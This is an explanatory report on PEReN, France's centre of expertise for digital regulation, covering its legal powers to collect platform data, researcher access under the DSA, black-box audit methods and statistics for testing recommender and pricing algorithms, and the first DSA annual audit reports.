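# PEReN's studies of recommendation algorithms and its methods for auditing online platforms

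## What PEReN does and what it has published

The Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique, or PEReN (centre of expertise for digital regulation), is a technical service of the French state. Its data scientists and developers build software, write studies and give advice for the public bodies that regulate online platforms such as social networks, marketplaces, video services and app stores. The government created it by decree on 31 August 2020. It answers jointly to the ministers for the economy, communication and digital affairs. The Directorate General for Enterprise, part of the economy ministry, handles its administration and pays for its staff.

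PEReN works for ministries and for regulators such as Arcom (audiovisual and digital communication), the CNIL (data protection) and the competition authority. Unlike these regulators, PEReN cannot rule that a platform has broken the law or impose a sanction. Written agreements set the legal terms of each partnership. PEReN signed seven in 2021, after an average wait of 120 days, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2021*.

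For investigations by the Autorité de la concurrence, the competition authority, PEReN supplied code, computing time and a member of its staff, who served as an outside rapporteur. The Autorité expected the agreement to speed up work on tools that retrieve online information automatically, and expected other state services to use those tools afterwards. PEReN prefers to build a component once, for one partner, and then offer it to the rest. It can also act without a request, through public research or by testing prototype tools under a special power to collect publicly accessible data. A decree of August 2025 in the official gazette, JORF (2025), sets the methods for using this power.

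Every year PEReN asks its partners what they need, weighs the work involved against the value to the partner, and sends the resulting programme to its three ministers for approval. So it is not independent in the way the CNIL is. The arrangement protects the regulators' independence more than PEReN's, since each authority receives the technical analysis and decides alone what to conclude from it. A May 2024 law on the digital space, known as the SREN law, gives PEReN somewhat more independence. It allows Arcom to ask PEReN for help auditing algorithms, and PEReN does that work "en toute indépendance" (in full independence), according to its *Rapport d’activité 2023*.

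PEReN is a small team, with 7 staff at the end of 2020 and 16 at the end of 2021. It reached its first ceiling of 20 full-time posts at the end of 2022. The ceiling rose to 25 in 2023 so that PEReN could take on generative AI, according to its *Rapport d’activité 2022*. The following year's report charts staff only as an index (2021 = 100), so 25 is a limit on posts, not a headcount. The workload grew much faster than the team. PEReN counted 25 projects in 2021, 14 of which ran late or changed in scale, and 70 in each of the next two years. From 2022 it had to decline or postpone some requests, and it gave preference to projects that needed the most advanced techniques or produced the most reusable tools.

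PEReN also has limited funds. It spent €130,000 in 2021, excluding staff and premises. It has since had no budget line of its own, and it asked for one in its reports on 2022 and 2023.

### Recommender systems, audits and the DSA

A recommender system is the algorithm that chooses and orders the content or products a platform shows to each user, such as the next video or the items that other customers bought together. It estimates a user's preferences from past activity and makes recommendations that serve an objective chosen by the platform. In its study of ways to measure diversity, PEReN pointed out that a system designed to maximise viewing time or the value of a shopping basket may offer a narrow range of content or products and reinforce existing biases.

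An audit is a structured test of whether an algorithm behaves as the law requires or as its operator says. PEReN's method is the black-box test, in which the auditor has no access to the source code, the model or the training data. The auditor sends the algorithm carefully chosen inputs, collects the outputs, and uses statistics to work out which factors drive the result or where a bias lies. Examining the source code and training data would be the most direct approach, but PEReN wanted a less intrusive one because unlimited access is hard for a platform to organise and raises questions of intellectual property and personal data.

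In November 2022, PEReN ran a competition in which 24 coders studied a fictional meal-delivery platform that used several different algorithms to set delivery prices. According to PEReN, the coders had to identify the algorithms and then sort the restaurants by the pricing method that applied to each. Auditing a real platform is harder because the auditor isn't given a clean dataset and no one confirms the right answer at the end.

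Much of the law that makes such tests useful is European. The Digital Services Act (DSA), EU Regulation 2022/2065, sets the duties of online intermediaries and puts the heaviest ones on very large platforms. It has applied to the largest platforms since late August 2023 and to all intermediaries since 17 February 2024. Very large platforms must identify, assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to infer a person's interests or traits. Arcom is France's coordinator for the DSA.

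A 2019 EU regulation, usually called P2B (platform to business), protects companies that sell through platforms. It requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their rankings, which are the factors that most influence the order of the results. Sellers cannot easily check whether the disclosed list is complete, and users who switch to a feed that supposedly works without profiling cannot easily check whether it does.

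### The case for checking from outside

Nicolas Deffieux, PEReN's director, argued for independent checks in his foreword to the 2021 activity report. His argument starts from what economists call information asymmetry, which here means that the company knows things about its own business that the regulator does not. Regulators have long been able to narrow this gap by designing incentives for firms to reveal information, or by compelling them through binding questionnaires, searches and hearings. Deffieux observed that supervision of platforms has mostly meant reading what the companies publish about themselves, such as transparency reports, and sending them questions.

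Both methods rely on the company's own account, which may be mistaken. Deffieux saw no particular reason to suspect that a firm would deliberately give a regulator a wrong answer, but he said that in exceptional cases one may try to hide an illegal practice if it knows it is being watched. He cited Volkswagen, which had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. He thought this showed how ingenious some companies can be at getting round checks that have become too routine. Deffieux concluded that regulators need to be able to run unannounced checks without the platform's help.

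The comparison shows only that platforms could behave differently under inspection. Deffieux named none that had. The point about honest mistakes is probably more important, since it holds even if every platform acts in good faith. A large company may not have a correct and current description of its own ranking system. The Volkswagen example also sets a demanding standard for PEReN's own work, because a test that a platform can recognise has the same weakness as the routine inspection. When PEReN tries out a prototype under its special data-collection power, it has to notify the platform first.

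Technical staff also have a more everyday use. Regulators had several times asked PEReN to sit in on meetings with platforms' engineers, where a company may say that a rule is technically impossible. PEReN's task was to distinguish real technical obstacles from strategic positions presented as technical ones. Deffieux did not object to companies opposing a regulation for commercial reasons, but he did object to their presenting those reasons as technical.

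He also said that a black-box test can check whether a platform has published all the variables it uses in a ranking, whether a dominant company favours its own products, or whether results differ by gender or religion, but it cannot fully explain an algorithm. Its results are only indications, and only a regulator can conclude that a company has broken the law. This limit follows from PEReN's legal position, but it also makes sense because a statistical difference between two groups of users may have a lawful explanation, and somebody has to hear the company's side before deciding. The tools can let regulators monitor platforms more continuously and open a formal procedure sooner.

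### The Éclairage series

PEReN explains technical subjects to non-specialists in a series called "Éclairage sur…" (roughly, "Light on…"). Each issue, or Éclairage, covers one question about digital regulation.

| No. | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2021 | Interoperability between online services |
| 2 | February 2022 | Security of mobile apps that users install from outside the official stores |
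| 3 | April 2022 | Privacy Sandbox, Google's proposed replacement for third-party advertising cookies |
| 4 | May 2022 | Detection of minors online |
| 5 | October 2022 | AMP, Google's technology for loading web pages faster on phones |
| 6 | April 2023 | ChatGPT and conversational AI models |
| 7 | April 2024 | Open source and AI |

PEReN updated the Privacy Sandbox issue in May 2024. It calls the series quarterly, which was about right for the first year. After October 2022, the gaps between new issues grew to six months and then a year.

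PEReN published its work on recommender systems in separate studies and in its activity reports, not in the first seven issues. This work includes a 2021 study of audit methods with Inria, the French computer science research institute; a review of what happens when recommendations stop relying on profiling; and a prototype for detecting filter bubbles. A filter bubble is a marked loss of diversity in a user's recommendations, caused by personalisation based on past behaviour.

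Several Éclairages began as work for the government. The first grew out of analyses for an interministerial group preparing France's position on the DSA and on its companion law for the most powerful platforms, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The issue on app distribution came from an analysis for the economy ministry officials negotiating the DMA, which aimed in part to open phones to other app stores. PEReN concluded that a more open system need not make users less safe. That may well be right, but it also supported the ministry's position in the negotiation.

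The issue on Google's Privacy Sandbox came out of a working group that PEReN ran for the competition authority, the CNIL, Arcom and the ministries of culture and the economy. Google's plan affected competition, privacy and media funding, so each body had a reason to study it. They all worked from the same technical analysis, but each remained free to reach its own view on whether the plan was lawful and to decide whether to share that view.

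The issue on minors is a good example of the series' method. PEReN worked with the CNIL and Olivier Blazy, a professor at the École polytechnique, consulted large social networks, and compared the age checks then in use. It found that almost no online service verified age reliably while respecting privacy. The partners then built a working prototype of what they called double anonymity, in which no single party can see both a user's identifying data and the sites the user visits. The prototype showed that such a system was technically possible, though PEReN acknowledged that nobody had yet put one into service.

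PEReN used a similar approach for the AMP issue. It interviewed publishers who had adopted Google's format, ran its own tests under real conditions and published the test code online so that others could repeat the measurements. Publishers had adopted AMP partly because it helped them in Google's search results. Many reconsidered as the technical constraints accumulated, and the end of that advantage in 2021 seems to have strengthened the trend. This issue comes closer to ranking algorithms than any other in the series, but it concerns a search engine.

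All three PEReN activity reports open with a note that some projects are too confidential to include or describe precisely, so outsiders cannot tell how much is missing. These projects probably include work supporting live investigations. If a platform or type of audit does not appear in the reports, that is only weak evidence that PEReN never looked at it.

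## Getting the data for an audit

To audit a platform from outside, PEReN needs to know what the platform shows and to whom. In its first full year, it had trouble getting even publicly accessible data. PEReN reported that some platforms had refused to cooperate. It also found French law too vague on scraping, the use of a program to collect such data from a site or app. These difficulties threatened to stop some projects. PEReN also worried about ending up with regulatory tools unsuited to their purpose.

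The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement No AC156*, which the government put forward in June 2021, describes one such refusal. A platform offered academic researchers an API, an interface through which outside programs can request data, but would not let PEReN use it. Collecting the same data automatically from the website was legally risky because platforms' terms of use expressly forbid it. The amendment doesn't name the platform or give its reasons. A government service is an unusual applicant for an academic programme, so the refusal isn't good evidence that the platform had something to hide.

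Several of the projects at stake came from regulators. The CSA, which regulated broadcasting, wanted to measure how well social networks' moderation tools worked and how prominently search engines and some social networks displayed content. Hadopi, the anti-piracy agency, wanted to know how much of the content on platforms earned money, and who paid for the advertising on sites that hosted pirated works. The two have since merged into Arcom.

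### The French power to collect public data

The government's proposal became Article 36 of the law of 25 October 2021 on access to cultural works. It allows PEReN to work for a regulator by agreement, run experiments on its own initiative, or do public research.

An agreement with a regulator can give PEReN access to data that no outsider could collect. The regulator may pass on documents and data it already holds, and PEReN may use them only to help that regulator. The agreement can also place named members of PEReN's staff under the regulator's authority. For public data, PEReN has built a shared collection tool, which it offers to partners that can show they have the legal power to collect the data.

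In this law, "experimentation" means building and testing a prototype regulatory tool. Article 36 originally allowed PEReN to use its special data collection power only for this work. PEReN may use software to collect publicly accessible data, including data visible only after logging in, which matters for social networks because they show little to visitors without an account. Under the 2021 wording, a platform could not refuse PEReN access to an API open to others, limit how much PEReN extracted from public databases, or invoke its terms of use. The power did not cover private data held by the platform. For example, PEReN could record what a video service recommended to PEReN's own account, but could not demand other users' viewing histories.

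Decree 2022-603 of 21 April 2022 named PEReN as the service that holds this power and set the conditions for using it. According to PEReN, the decree also allowed more public bodies to ask for its help.

PEReN may collect only the data an experiment strictly needs. As the "data controller", it is legally responsible for the security of any personal data and for respecting people's rights over them. It must destroy the data when the work ends, and at the latest nine months after collection. Regulators receive the finished tool but not the data. The government told the Assemblée nationale that the data served only as test samples and should play no part in enforcement against a platform or an individual.

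This separation prevents regulators from using PEReN to get round the limits on their own investigative powers. But it also means that nobody can check a surprising result against the original data after a year, and that a regulator without its own collection power may receive a tool it cannot use. The transport regulator, ART, which oversees digital travel services such as journey planners, faced a similar problem. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale praised the data collection that a few ART staff had carried out with PEReN's tools, at no extra cost. But PEReN's support had an experimental legal basis, and the amendment proposed a new procedure for ART's own staff.

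The privacy of the people whose posts or accounts PEReN collects is a harder problem, since they usually haven't agreed to the collection. PEReN tries to reduce the personal data it needs. When it studied viral posts on Twitter, it looked at how fast a post spread and how many accounts shared it, and did not analyse the text or the people involved. It used only account metadata for a prototype that detected automated accounts, and said that this avoided personal data altogether. That claim seems too strong, because metadata can be personal data if the account belongs to an identifiable person, and a program has to examine real people's accounts to separate them from the automated ones.

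### A wider power with less force

The SREN law of 21 May 2024 rewrote Article 36. PEReN may now use automated collection for experimentation and for public research, which expressly includes research on systemic risks under the DSA. It may keep research data for up to five years but may not use the data for anything else.

The law also widened the range of companies from which PEReN may collect. As France told the European Commission, in a reply that forms the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission* (2025), the range includes:

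- the core platform services listed in the Digital Markets Act
- online services that process content, goods or services by algorithm
- platforms' partners and subcontractors
- providers of operating systems
- providers of AI systems

The company can be established in any country. The new text also seems to let PEReN read data that a company's software stores or processes on PEReN's own devices, which would help with auditing phone apps.

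But the same law weakened PEReN's position against unwilling platforms. France compared the old and new wording in its notice to Brussels, the European Commission's *Mitteilung der Kommission* (2025). The old text barred platforms from refusing API access, limiting extraction or relying on their terms of use. The new text only allows PEReN to collect public data regardless of terms of use and licences. A platform therefore still cannot object that PEReN has broken its terms, but Article 36 no longer expressly forbids platforms to refuse API access. Such a refusal was the government's main example when it asked for the power in 2021.

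The change followed observations from the Commission on the draft law. The old wording was hard to reconcile with two pieces of EU law. The DSA harmonises the duties of online intermediaries across the EU, which leaves little room for national additions. Under the older e-commerce directive, an online service is subject mainly to the law of the country where it is established, which for many large platforms is Ireland. France replied that the revised text conflicts with neither because it places no obligation on platforms. The argument is sound, but only because France gave up the part of the power that bound platforms. The Commission had not commented on the 2022 decree, which applied the old wording.

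The French government's *Decree No 2025-856 of 27 August 2025* extends the existing conditions to public research and to the new range of services. The CNIL gave its opinion on the text on 26 September 2024, as it had on the draft of the 2022 decree.

PEReN sends a company a notice before collecting data. The company then has six weeks in which it may inform PEReN of risks to the security of its service, the way to use any relevant API, and known problems of quality or bias in the data. PEReN must take account of comments that arrive in time, but a company that doesn't respond faces no penalty. The 2025 decree made the company's response optional by amending Article 3 of the 2022 decree. The English translation replaces "They shall inform" with "They may inform", which could suggest that PEReN's own notice is now optional. The French government's original, *Décret n° 2025-856 du 27 août 2025*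 (2025), uses the singular "il", which can mean "he" or "it", and France's explanations to the Commission indicate that it refers to the company.

A company that has been notified is less likely to mistake the collection for an attack, and it may be able to warn PEReN that some of the data is unreliable. But six weeks' notice also gives a dishonest company time to prepare, a weakness Deffieux illustrated with Volkswagen. This does little harm when PEReN is testing a prototype, since the aim is to find out whether the tool works. It is more serious for public research, because people will use the findings. A regulator that later runs the tool under its own powers does not have to give the company this particular notice, so the unannounced checks Deffieux wanted are more likely to come from regulators than from PEReN.

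### Data that users pass on

Users can supply some of the data that a platform will not give an auditor. Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a service, which they may keep or pass to someone else. An auditor can use these copies without the platform's permission or a special legal power, as long as the users agree and the auditor handles the data lawfully.

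In practice the right is hard to use. PEReN found that some platforms lacked the technical means to answer requests properly and that others returned files that an ordinary person could hardly work with. In 2021 it built a prototype tool that displays the files in a readable form after the user obtains them from the platform and loads them. The tool can then anonymise the data, and the user decides whether to share the result for studies of how platforms work. PEReN developed the anonymisation with the CNIL to make sure it matched the best available techniques.

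PEReN concluded that recent research made it possible to produce data that were detailed, anonymous and more informative than the figures platforms have to publish. This is a promising source for auditing recommender systems, because a newly created account cannot easily imitate a real user's history. But Article 20 covers data that the user provided, so a copy may leave out the platform's inferences about the user and the recommendations the user ignored. An auditor looking for a filter bubble needs the ignored recommendations as much as the ones the user clicked on.

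A long viewing history can identify a person even without a name, but if a donation tool shortens or blurs the history to anonymise it, the auditor can no longer follow how recommendations changed over time. People who request and donate their files are also unlikely to be typical users. PEReN's prototype could make donation easier, but it could not correct for who chose to donate. A study using donated data would have to recruit a balanced group or state whom its results describe.

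### Access under the DSA

Article 40 of the DSA requires only very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to provide data. The rules differ for regulators, vetted researchers and users of public data.

| Who may ask | What they may obtain | Permitted purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission, or the regulator in the platform's country of establishment | Data needed to check compliance, and explanations of algorithms such as recommender systems | Supervision under the DSA |
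| Vetted researchers, through that regulator | Data that the public cannot see | Research on systemic risks in the EU and on platforms' measures against them |
| Other qualifying researchers, including some at non-profit bodies, directly from the platform | Data publicly accessible on the platform's interface | Research on systemic risks in the EU |

Regulators have the strongest rights. The European Commission (2023), in its call for evidence on the new rules, described their access as a means of monitoring platforms and assessing compliance. For a platform established in Ireland, however, only the Irish regulator has this right at national level. Arcom cannot use it alone, and PEReN does not have it. PEReN assists Arcom, and the SREN law lets it offer help without being asked. The law also requires Arcom to involve PEReN when the EU builds its shared technical expertise.

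A vetted researcher has to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that the data will be secure. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, either on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must also propose another way of meeting the request.

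The trade-secret argument has some merit. An audit of recommendations mostly needs records of what users saw, not the source code, but a large enough set of these records also reveals something about the algorithm. PEReN's own audit methods depend on this, and a competitor could learn from the same records. This risk is a reason to control who sees the data and where they work on them, but a much weaker reason to refuse a researcher who accepts those controls. The security argument is convincing when a request would expose the defences against spam or fake accounts, but less so when it covers an ordinary history of recommendations.

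The DSA deals with privacy mainly by requiring researchers to protect personal data and to ask only for what their project needs. Privacy is not one of the two grounds on which a platform may ask for changes. Some people who favour access still wanted tighter limits. The response to the draft rules from CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights organisation, asked the Commission to bar law enforcement bodies from becoming vetted researchers. This objection does not apply directly to PEReN, which has no powers of coercion or punishment. But PEReN answers to three ministers, and the DSA's test of independence concerns commercial interests, not governments. Anyone worried about states obtaining users' data through research would want to know which bodies PEReN works for.

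In May 2022, before the DSA became law, Arcom opened a consultation on researchers' access to platform data. Arcom's *Régulation numérique et chercheurs* (2023) reports that the main difficulty for researchers in France was restricted or incomplete access, which it attributes to limits set by the platforms. Arcom also replied to the Commission's call for evidence. Its proposals, in Arcom's *Accès des chercheurs aux données des plateformes* (2023), included protecting the access researchers already had and helping to decide which new data and API updates they needed most. Protecting existing access was a reasonable priority, because a new legal procedure does researchers little good if a platform closes a working API while they wait for approval.

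The Commission published a draft of the detailed rules on 29 October 2024 and took comments until 26 November, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches consultation on rules governing researchers’ access to data* (2024). The draft covered data formats, documentation and the application procedure. It also required each very large platform to establish an inventory of its data, which is the first observation in Tech Policy Press' *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40*. Outsiders can hardly ask for a dataset without knowing that it exists. An inventory would help with this, and would also help Arcom and researchers decide which data to ask for first.

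The European Commission adopted the final rules on 1 July 2025. Its *Règlement délégué (UE) …/... de la Commission du 1.7.2025* (2025) sets the conditions and procedures for sharing data with vetted researchers. The rules address the complaint about incomplete access by giving these researchers a way to get data that platforms had kept to themselves. They do much less for the existing access that Arcom wants to protect, which is often access to public data through an API. That access depends on a separate paragraph, Article 40(12), under which researchers apply directly to the platform, without a regulator examining their application first. The platform must provide access without undue delay or risk a sanction.

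France told the European Commission in 2025 that PEReN had used Article 40(12) with very large platforms and search engines, "but not always successfully". The difficulties PEReN had reported four years earlier had therefore not ended, despite a legal duty backed by sanctions. France did not say how many requests failed or why, so its reply does not show which platforms were at fault.

For a very large platform, PEReN's legal route now depends on the question. To study the spread of disinformation, it can use Article 40(12), and the platform must respond. France accepts that PEReN may then use the data only to study systemic risks, and that the French collection rules do not apply. To find out whether a marketplace favours its own products, which is mainly a competition question, PEReN will probably have to rely on Article 36 and collect what it can without the company's help. The same is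 true of any question about a platform too small for Article 40.

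## Testing an algorithm from outside

Once an auditor can collect data lawfully, the basic routine of a black-box test is simple. In *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022), Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan describe an auditor who queries the platform with only an ordinary user's access, collects the answers and publishes an analysis. It is harder to decide what to ask, how much access to seek and which inputs to send, and to work out how much the answers prove.

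### Choosing the question and the inputs

An auditor cannot test a question as broad as whether a video app harms young people. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) recommends breaking a broad risk into scenarios that each specify the people at risk, the harm and the part of the platform involved. In one example, a young adult in a personal crisis sees far too much self-harm content in a social media timeline. An auditor can test this by measuring how much of that content appears for profiles with a particular history and comparing it with the amount shown to other profiles.

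The auditor has to specify which part of the platform to test because few platforms have a single algorithm. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six features on YouTube that recommend content, including the homepage, search and autoplay. On TikTok, automated checks first screen a new video for illegal or offensive material. TikTok then shows the video to a small number of users to learn more about it before deciding whether it suits a particular person. If a video never reaches any test profile, any of these stages could be the cause.

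Auditors also need to settle the question before looking at the results. Suppose an auditor compares two groups across 20 categories of content and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

The right depth of access depends on how detailed an answer the regulator needs and what it can afford. PEReN and Inria studied this trade-off in 2021 for the Ministry of Culture, which was taking part in an international working group on the diversity of online content. According to the summary in PEReN's activity report, they ranked audit methods by their cost to the regulator and the platform, and by how detailed an examination of the algorithm each allowed. They also looked at how an outside auditor could collect the representative data needed for meaningful statistics in a black-box test.

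For an algorithm that sets prices or plans routes, the input is just a request. In 2021, PEReN helped the transport regulator, ART, send requests to about ten journey planners, some covering the whole country and others covering two regions. This helped ART better understand how the planners ranked routes.

A recommender system's main input is the user's history, so the auditor has to create test profiles, which are artificial users with controlled histories. In 2022, PEReN built some from cookies, the small files that record a user's browsing, and confirmed that such profiles could help in studying recommender systems. But the code depended so heavily on the platform that PEReN expected to build tools case by case. Comparing platforms therefore takes a lot of work, since an auditor cannot move a set of profiles from one to the next.

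The auditor should collect results for all the profiles at the same time, because popular content can change by the hour. Creating pairs of profiles with identical histories also helps, because any difference between their results is noise. A difference between groups means little unless it is clearly larger than that noise.

### Measuring who sees what

The 2021 study examined three tests. An auditor can measure which categories of content the algorithm recommends to which groups of users, check whether some categories benefit more than others, or build a simplified model of the algorithm.

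The exposure test divides users into groups and content into categories, then counts how many recommendations each group receives from each category. In an invented example, an auditor creates two groups of 40 test profiles and collects 50 recommendations for each profile, or 2,000 per group. News makes up 24% of the recommendations in one group and 18% in the other. If every recommendation were independent, the 95% margin of error on this 6-point gap would be about 2.5 points, and the auditor could be fairly confident that the groups differ.

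But recommendations to the same profile are not independent, since a profile that receives one news video will probably receive more. Statisticians measure this with the within-profile correlation, ρ. It is 0 when two recommendations to the same profile are no more alike than two recommendations to different profiles in the group, and 1 when each profile receives either only news or no news. With *m* recommendations per profile, the correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

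With 50 recommendations, even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by 5.9. The margin of error grows by the square root of 5.9, to about 6.1 points, so the 6-point gap may be due to chance. The 2,000 recommendations in each group contain about as much information as 340 independent ones.

The auditor could respond by collecting more recommendations or by creating more profiles:

| Profiles per group | Recommendations per profile | Total per group | Margin of error (points) |
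|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 6.1 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 5.9 |
| 80 | 25 | 2,000 | 4.6 |
| 80 | 50 | 4,000 | 4.3 |

Adding profiles reduces the margin much more than collecting more recommendations per profile. Doubling the number of profiles reduces it even if the total number of recommendations stays the same. With only 40 profiles per group, an unlimited number of recommendations would still leave a margin of about 5.6 points. The auditor does not know the correlation in advance, so it makes sense to estimate it in a small pilot before running the full test. The extra profiles also need varied histories, because 80 copies of one artificial user show only how the platform treats that user.

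Recommender systems are meant to show different things to different people, so even a clear difference in what users see matters to a regulator only if it might break a legal rule, such as a ban on gender discrimination.

The test for bias measures whether the algorithm favours or disfavours a category overall, and the result depends on the benchmark. Suppose French songs make up 30% of a music service's catalogue, 45% of what its users play and 38% of its recommendations. The algorithm favours French songs compared with the catalogue but disfavours them compared with listening. Both findings are correct, so the regulator has to choose the benchmark that fits the purpose of the rule, preferably before seeing the figures.

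### Recovering the main parameters

For the third test, the auditor fits a simplified model, such as a weighted sum or a short decision tree, to the algorithm's inputs and outputs. The model shows which factors have the most influence. The auditor should then check whether it predicts the algorithm's answers to new requests.

A simplified model only approximates the algorithm. In teaching slides on audits, Le Merrer (2023) advised against trying to reconstruct the whole black box, because the algorithms are far too large, and recommended testing particular properties locally, meaning within the range of inputs that the auditor tried. Outside that range, a model may be wrong, as when one fitted to dinner deliveries in Paris is used to predict Sunday morning deliveries in Lille.

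PEReN first tried its approach on pricing, which is easier to study than a recommendation feed because each request returns a single number. In 2021 it worked with Regalia, an Inria team that studies algorithms, to test the method on artificial data for a pricing algorithm. PEReN reported that the method could identify causal relationships between the variables, as well as hidden variables that affected the price.

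A hidden variable is a factor missing from the auditor's data. If two orders match on every recorded factor but have different prices, either a hidden variable affects the price or the platform varies its prices at random. Sending the same order several times, from different accounts and phones, helps to show which is true. PEReN has also published a Python version of RCIT, a statistical test of whether two quantities are still related after accounting for others. An auditor could use such a test to check whether the type of phone affects the price among orders with the same distance and time of day.

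Artificial data allowed PEReN to check the method against a known answer, but a real platform may use factors that nobody thought to include.

PEReN moved to live testing in 2022, under its special power to collect public data. It queried a platform's public interface without the platform's active help, and developed ways to choose each batch of requests automatically so that it needed fewer requests overall. PEReN did not name the platform in its account of the experiment or say how much these methods reduced the number of requests.

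Suppose a delivery fee jumps at some unknown distance between 0 and 8 kilometres. An auditor who tries distances at 10-metre intervals needs about 800 requests to find the jump, while one who starts in the middle and uses each answer to rule out half the remaining range needs about ten. But real prices may have several thresholds and change with demand during the test. PEReN said that its components could be adapted to such prices.

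PEReN's November 2022 coding competition added another difficulty because its fictional delivery platform used several pricing algorithms at once. An auditor who pools all the data may find a rule that the platform does not use. If half the restaurants charge by distance and half by time of day, a single model will show both factors having a moderate effect everywhere. Real platforms can create the same problem when they test different versions of an algorithm on different users. PEReN's account of the event gives no scores, so it does not show how often skilled coders can solve the problem.

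### Checking what platforms disclose

Article 27 of the DSA gives users a protection similar to the one the P2B regulation gives sellers. It requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems and explain their relative importance. A black-box test can compare either kind of disclosure with what the platform does.

An auditor can treat a platform's disclosed list of ranking factors as a set of predictions to test. Suppose a marketplace states that price, delivery time and customer ratings determine its ranking. The auditor compares offers that differ only in delivery time and checks whether the faster one ranks higher, then does the same for price and ratings. Next, the auditor tests factors that are not on the list, such as whether the seller pays to use the marketplace's own warehouses.

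If sellers who use the warehouses rank higher, the list may be incomplete, or those sellers may deliver faster, and delivery time is on the list. The auditor therefore has to compare sellers with the same delivery time. The disclosure may be accurate if the advantage disappears, but if it remains, the regulator has a good reason to ask the marketplace for an explanation.

Such a test is better at finding an omission than at confirming that a list is complete. An auditor can only test factors that it can observe or vary, and a marketplace has data that outsiders lack, such as how often shoppers return a seller's products. The law requires disclosure of only the *main* parameters, so leaving out a factor with a small effect is not necessarily a breach. The test can measure the effect, but how large it must be for a parameter to count as "main" is a legal question.

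### How a test can mislead

Test profiles may behave unlike real people. A program that watches only football videos, each to the end, gives the algorithm a much clearer signal than someone who likes football but also watches recipes and doesn't finish every video. The program's feed may therefore be far narrower than a real user's. An auditor can reduce this problem by basing profiles on viewing histories that users have donated, and by checking whether the findings hold when the profiles behave differently.

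The algorithm may also change during the test or soon afterwards, because platforms keep retraining their models and updating their code. *Auditing the mutations of online AI-models* (Verney, Le Merrer and Trédan, 2022) proposed a doctoral project on this problem, to be supervised by PEReN, Inria and the French research laboratory LAAS-CNRS. Existing methods could detect only whether a model had changed. The project aimed to measure, with few requests, how far a model had moved from a reference version and whether it was moving towards compliance with the law. It would start by deliberately altering a large public model and testing which measures detected the change most efficiently.

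Such a measure would let a regulator repeat a small test every week and run a full audit only when the test showed a change. PEReN took on a doctoral student in 2022 with Inria, the CNRS and the University of Rennes.

The hardest case is a platform that recognises the auditor and gives it different answers. The doctoral proposal also covered this case. Its supervisors wanted to design ways a platform could disrupt the measurement and to look for mathematical proofs of when auditing becomes impossible.

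*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, a 2024 paper on the same problem, describes the audit as a game. The platform first declares what family of models it uses. It may present a fair model during the audit and switch to a more accurate but unfair one afterwards. To limit this, the auditor tries to choose questions so that all models in the family that give the same answers are about equally fair.

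This can work if the family is simple. But a very flexible model can reproduce every answer from the audit and still behave quite differently on all other inputs, so knowing the family hardly helps. Earlier researchers had demonstrated their method only with linear models and small datasets, and the paper leaves open whether practical, robust audits are possible.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes that auditors use what they already know about the task. The auditor starts with a set of models the platform could plausibly be using. A platform that wants to look fair has to alter some of its answers, and the altered answers may no longer fit any plausible model. The paper assumes a worst case for the auditor, in which the platform can recognise all the audit's requests and sees them all before answering any.

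This remedy seems better suited to decisions such as lending, where records show who repaid, than to recommendations, where there is no correct feed to compare with. Donated data could help here too, by letting the auditor compare test profiles with real users who have similar histories. If the test profiles consistently receive a more varied feed, the auditor should suspect either the profiles or the platform. The auditor should keep some of these comparisons private, since a platform that knows what the auditor expects can adjust its answers to match.

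Sending requests in stages, as PEReN did in its pricing work, prevents the platform from seeing the whole test in advance. In a 2023 audit of a route planner, PEReN also made its data collection look as much like an ordinary user's activity as possible. PEReN said it did this to avoid disturbing the service, but imitating a user also makes an auditor harder to spot. The imitation offers less protection when PEReN has already notified the company.

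Other limits remain even if the platform is honest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) discusses the objection that black-box requests cannot examine a system's parts separately or suggest how to fix one that breaks the rules. For instance, a test may show that women see fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs without showing whether the cause is the training data, the advertisers' bids or the ranking. This limit is less serious for a regulator than for an engineer, because the regulator can require a lawful result and leave the company to find the fault.

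### The annual audits under the DSA

Very large platforms must also undergo an independent audit every year under Article 37 of the DSA. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

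The auditors followed a general assurance standard whose techniques come from financial auditing. Under it, auditors inspect documents and sometimes code, interview managers, and both observe procedures and carry them out again themselves. These techniques can reveal things that a black-box test cannot, such as which internal controls exist, but they are less informative about a system that may behave differently next week.

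The auditors also checked the same duty in very different ways. Article 27 requires platforms that offer several recommendation options to let users choose between them. For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the choice influenced them, without saying by how much. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the setting was available and easy to reach. KPMG acknowledged that it lacked the evidence to determine whether TikTok's options had worked properly throughout the period.

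Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones even though their auditors had similar difficulty verifying compliance. If this pattern is general, auditors have an incentive not to mention what they could not check. But KPMG audited only TikTok, so the difference could mean that KPMG was stricter than EY. The public reports also leave out confidential annexes, which may describe more technical testing.

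Test profiles can catch some errors that a review of documents would miss. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain accounts with the message "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. The researchers could tell the explanation was false because they knew each account's full history.

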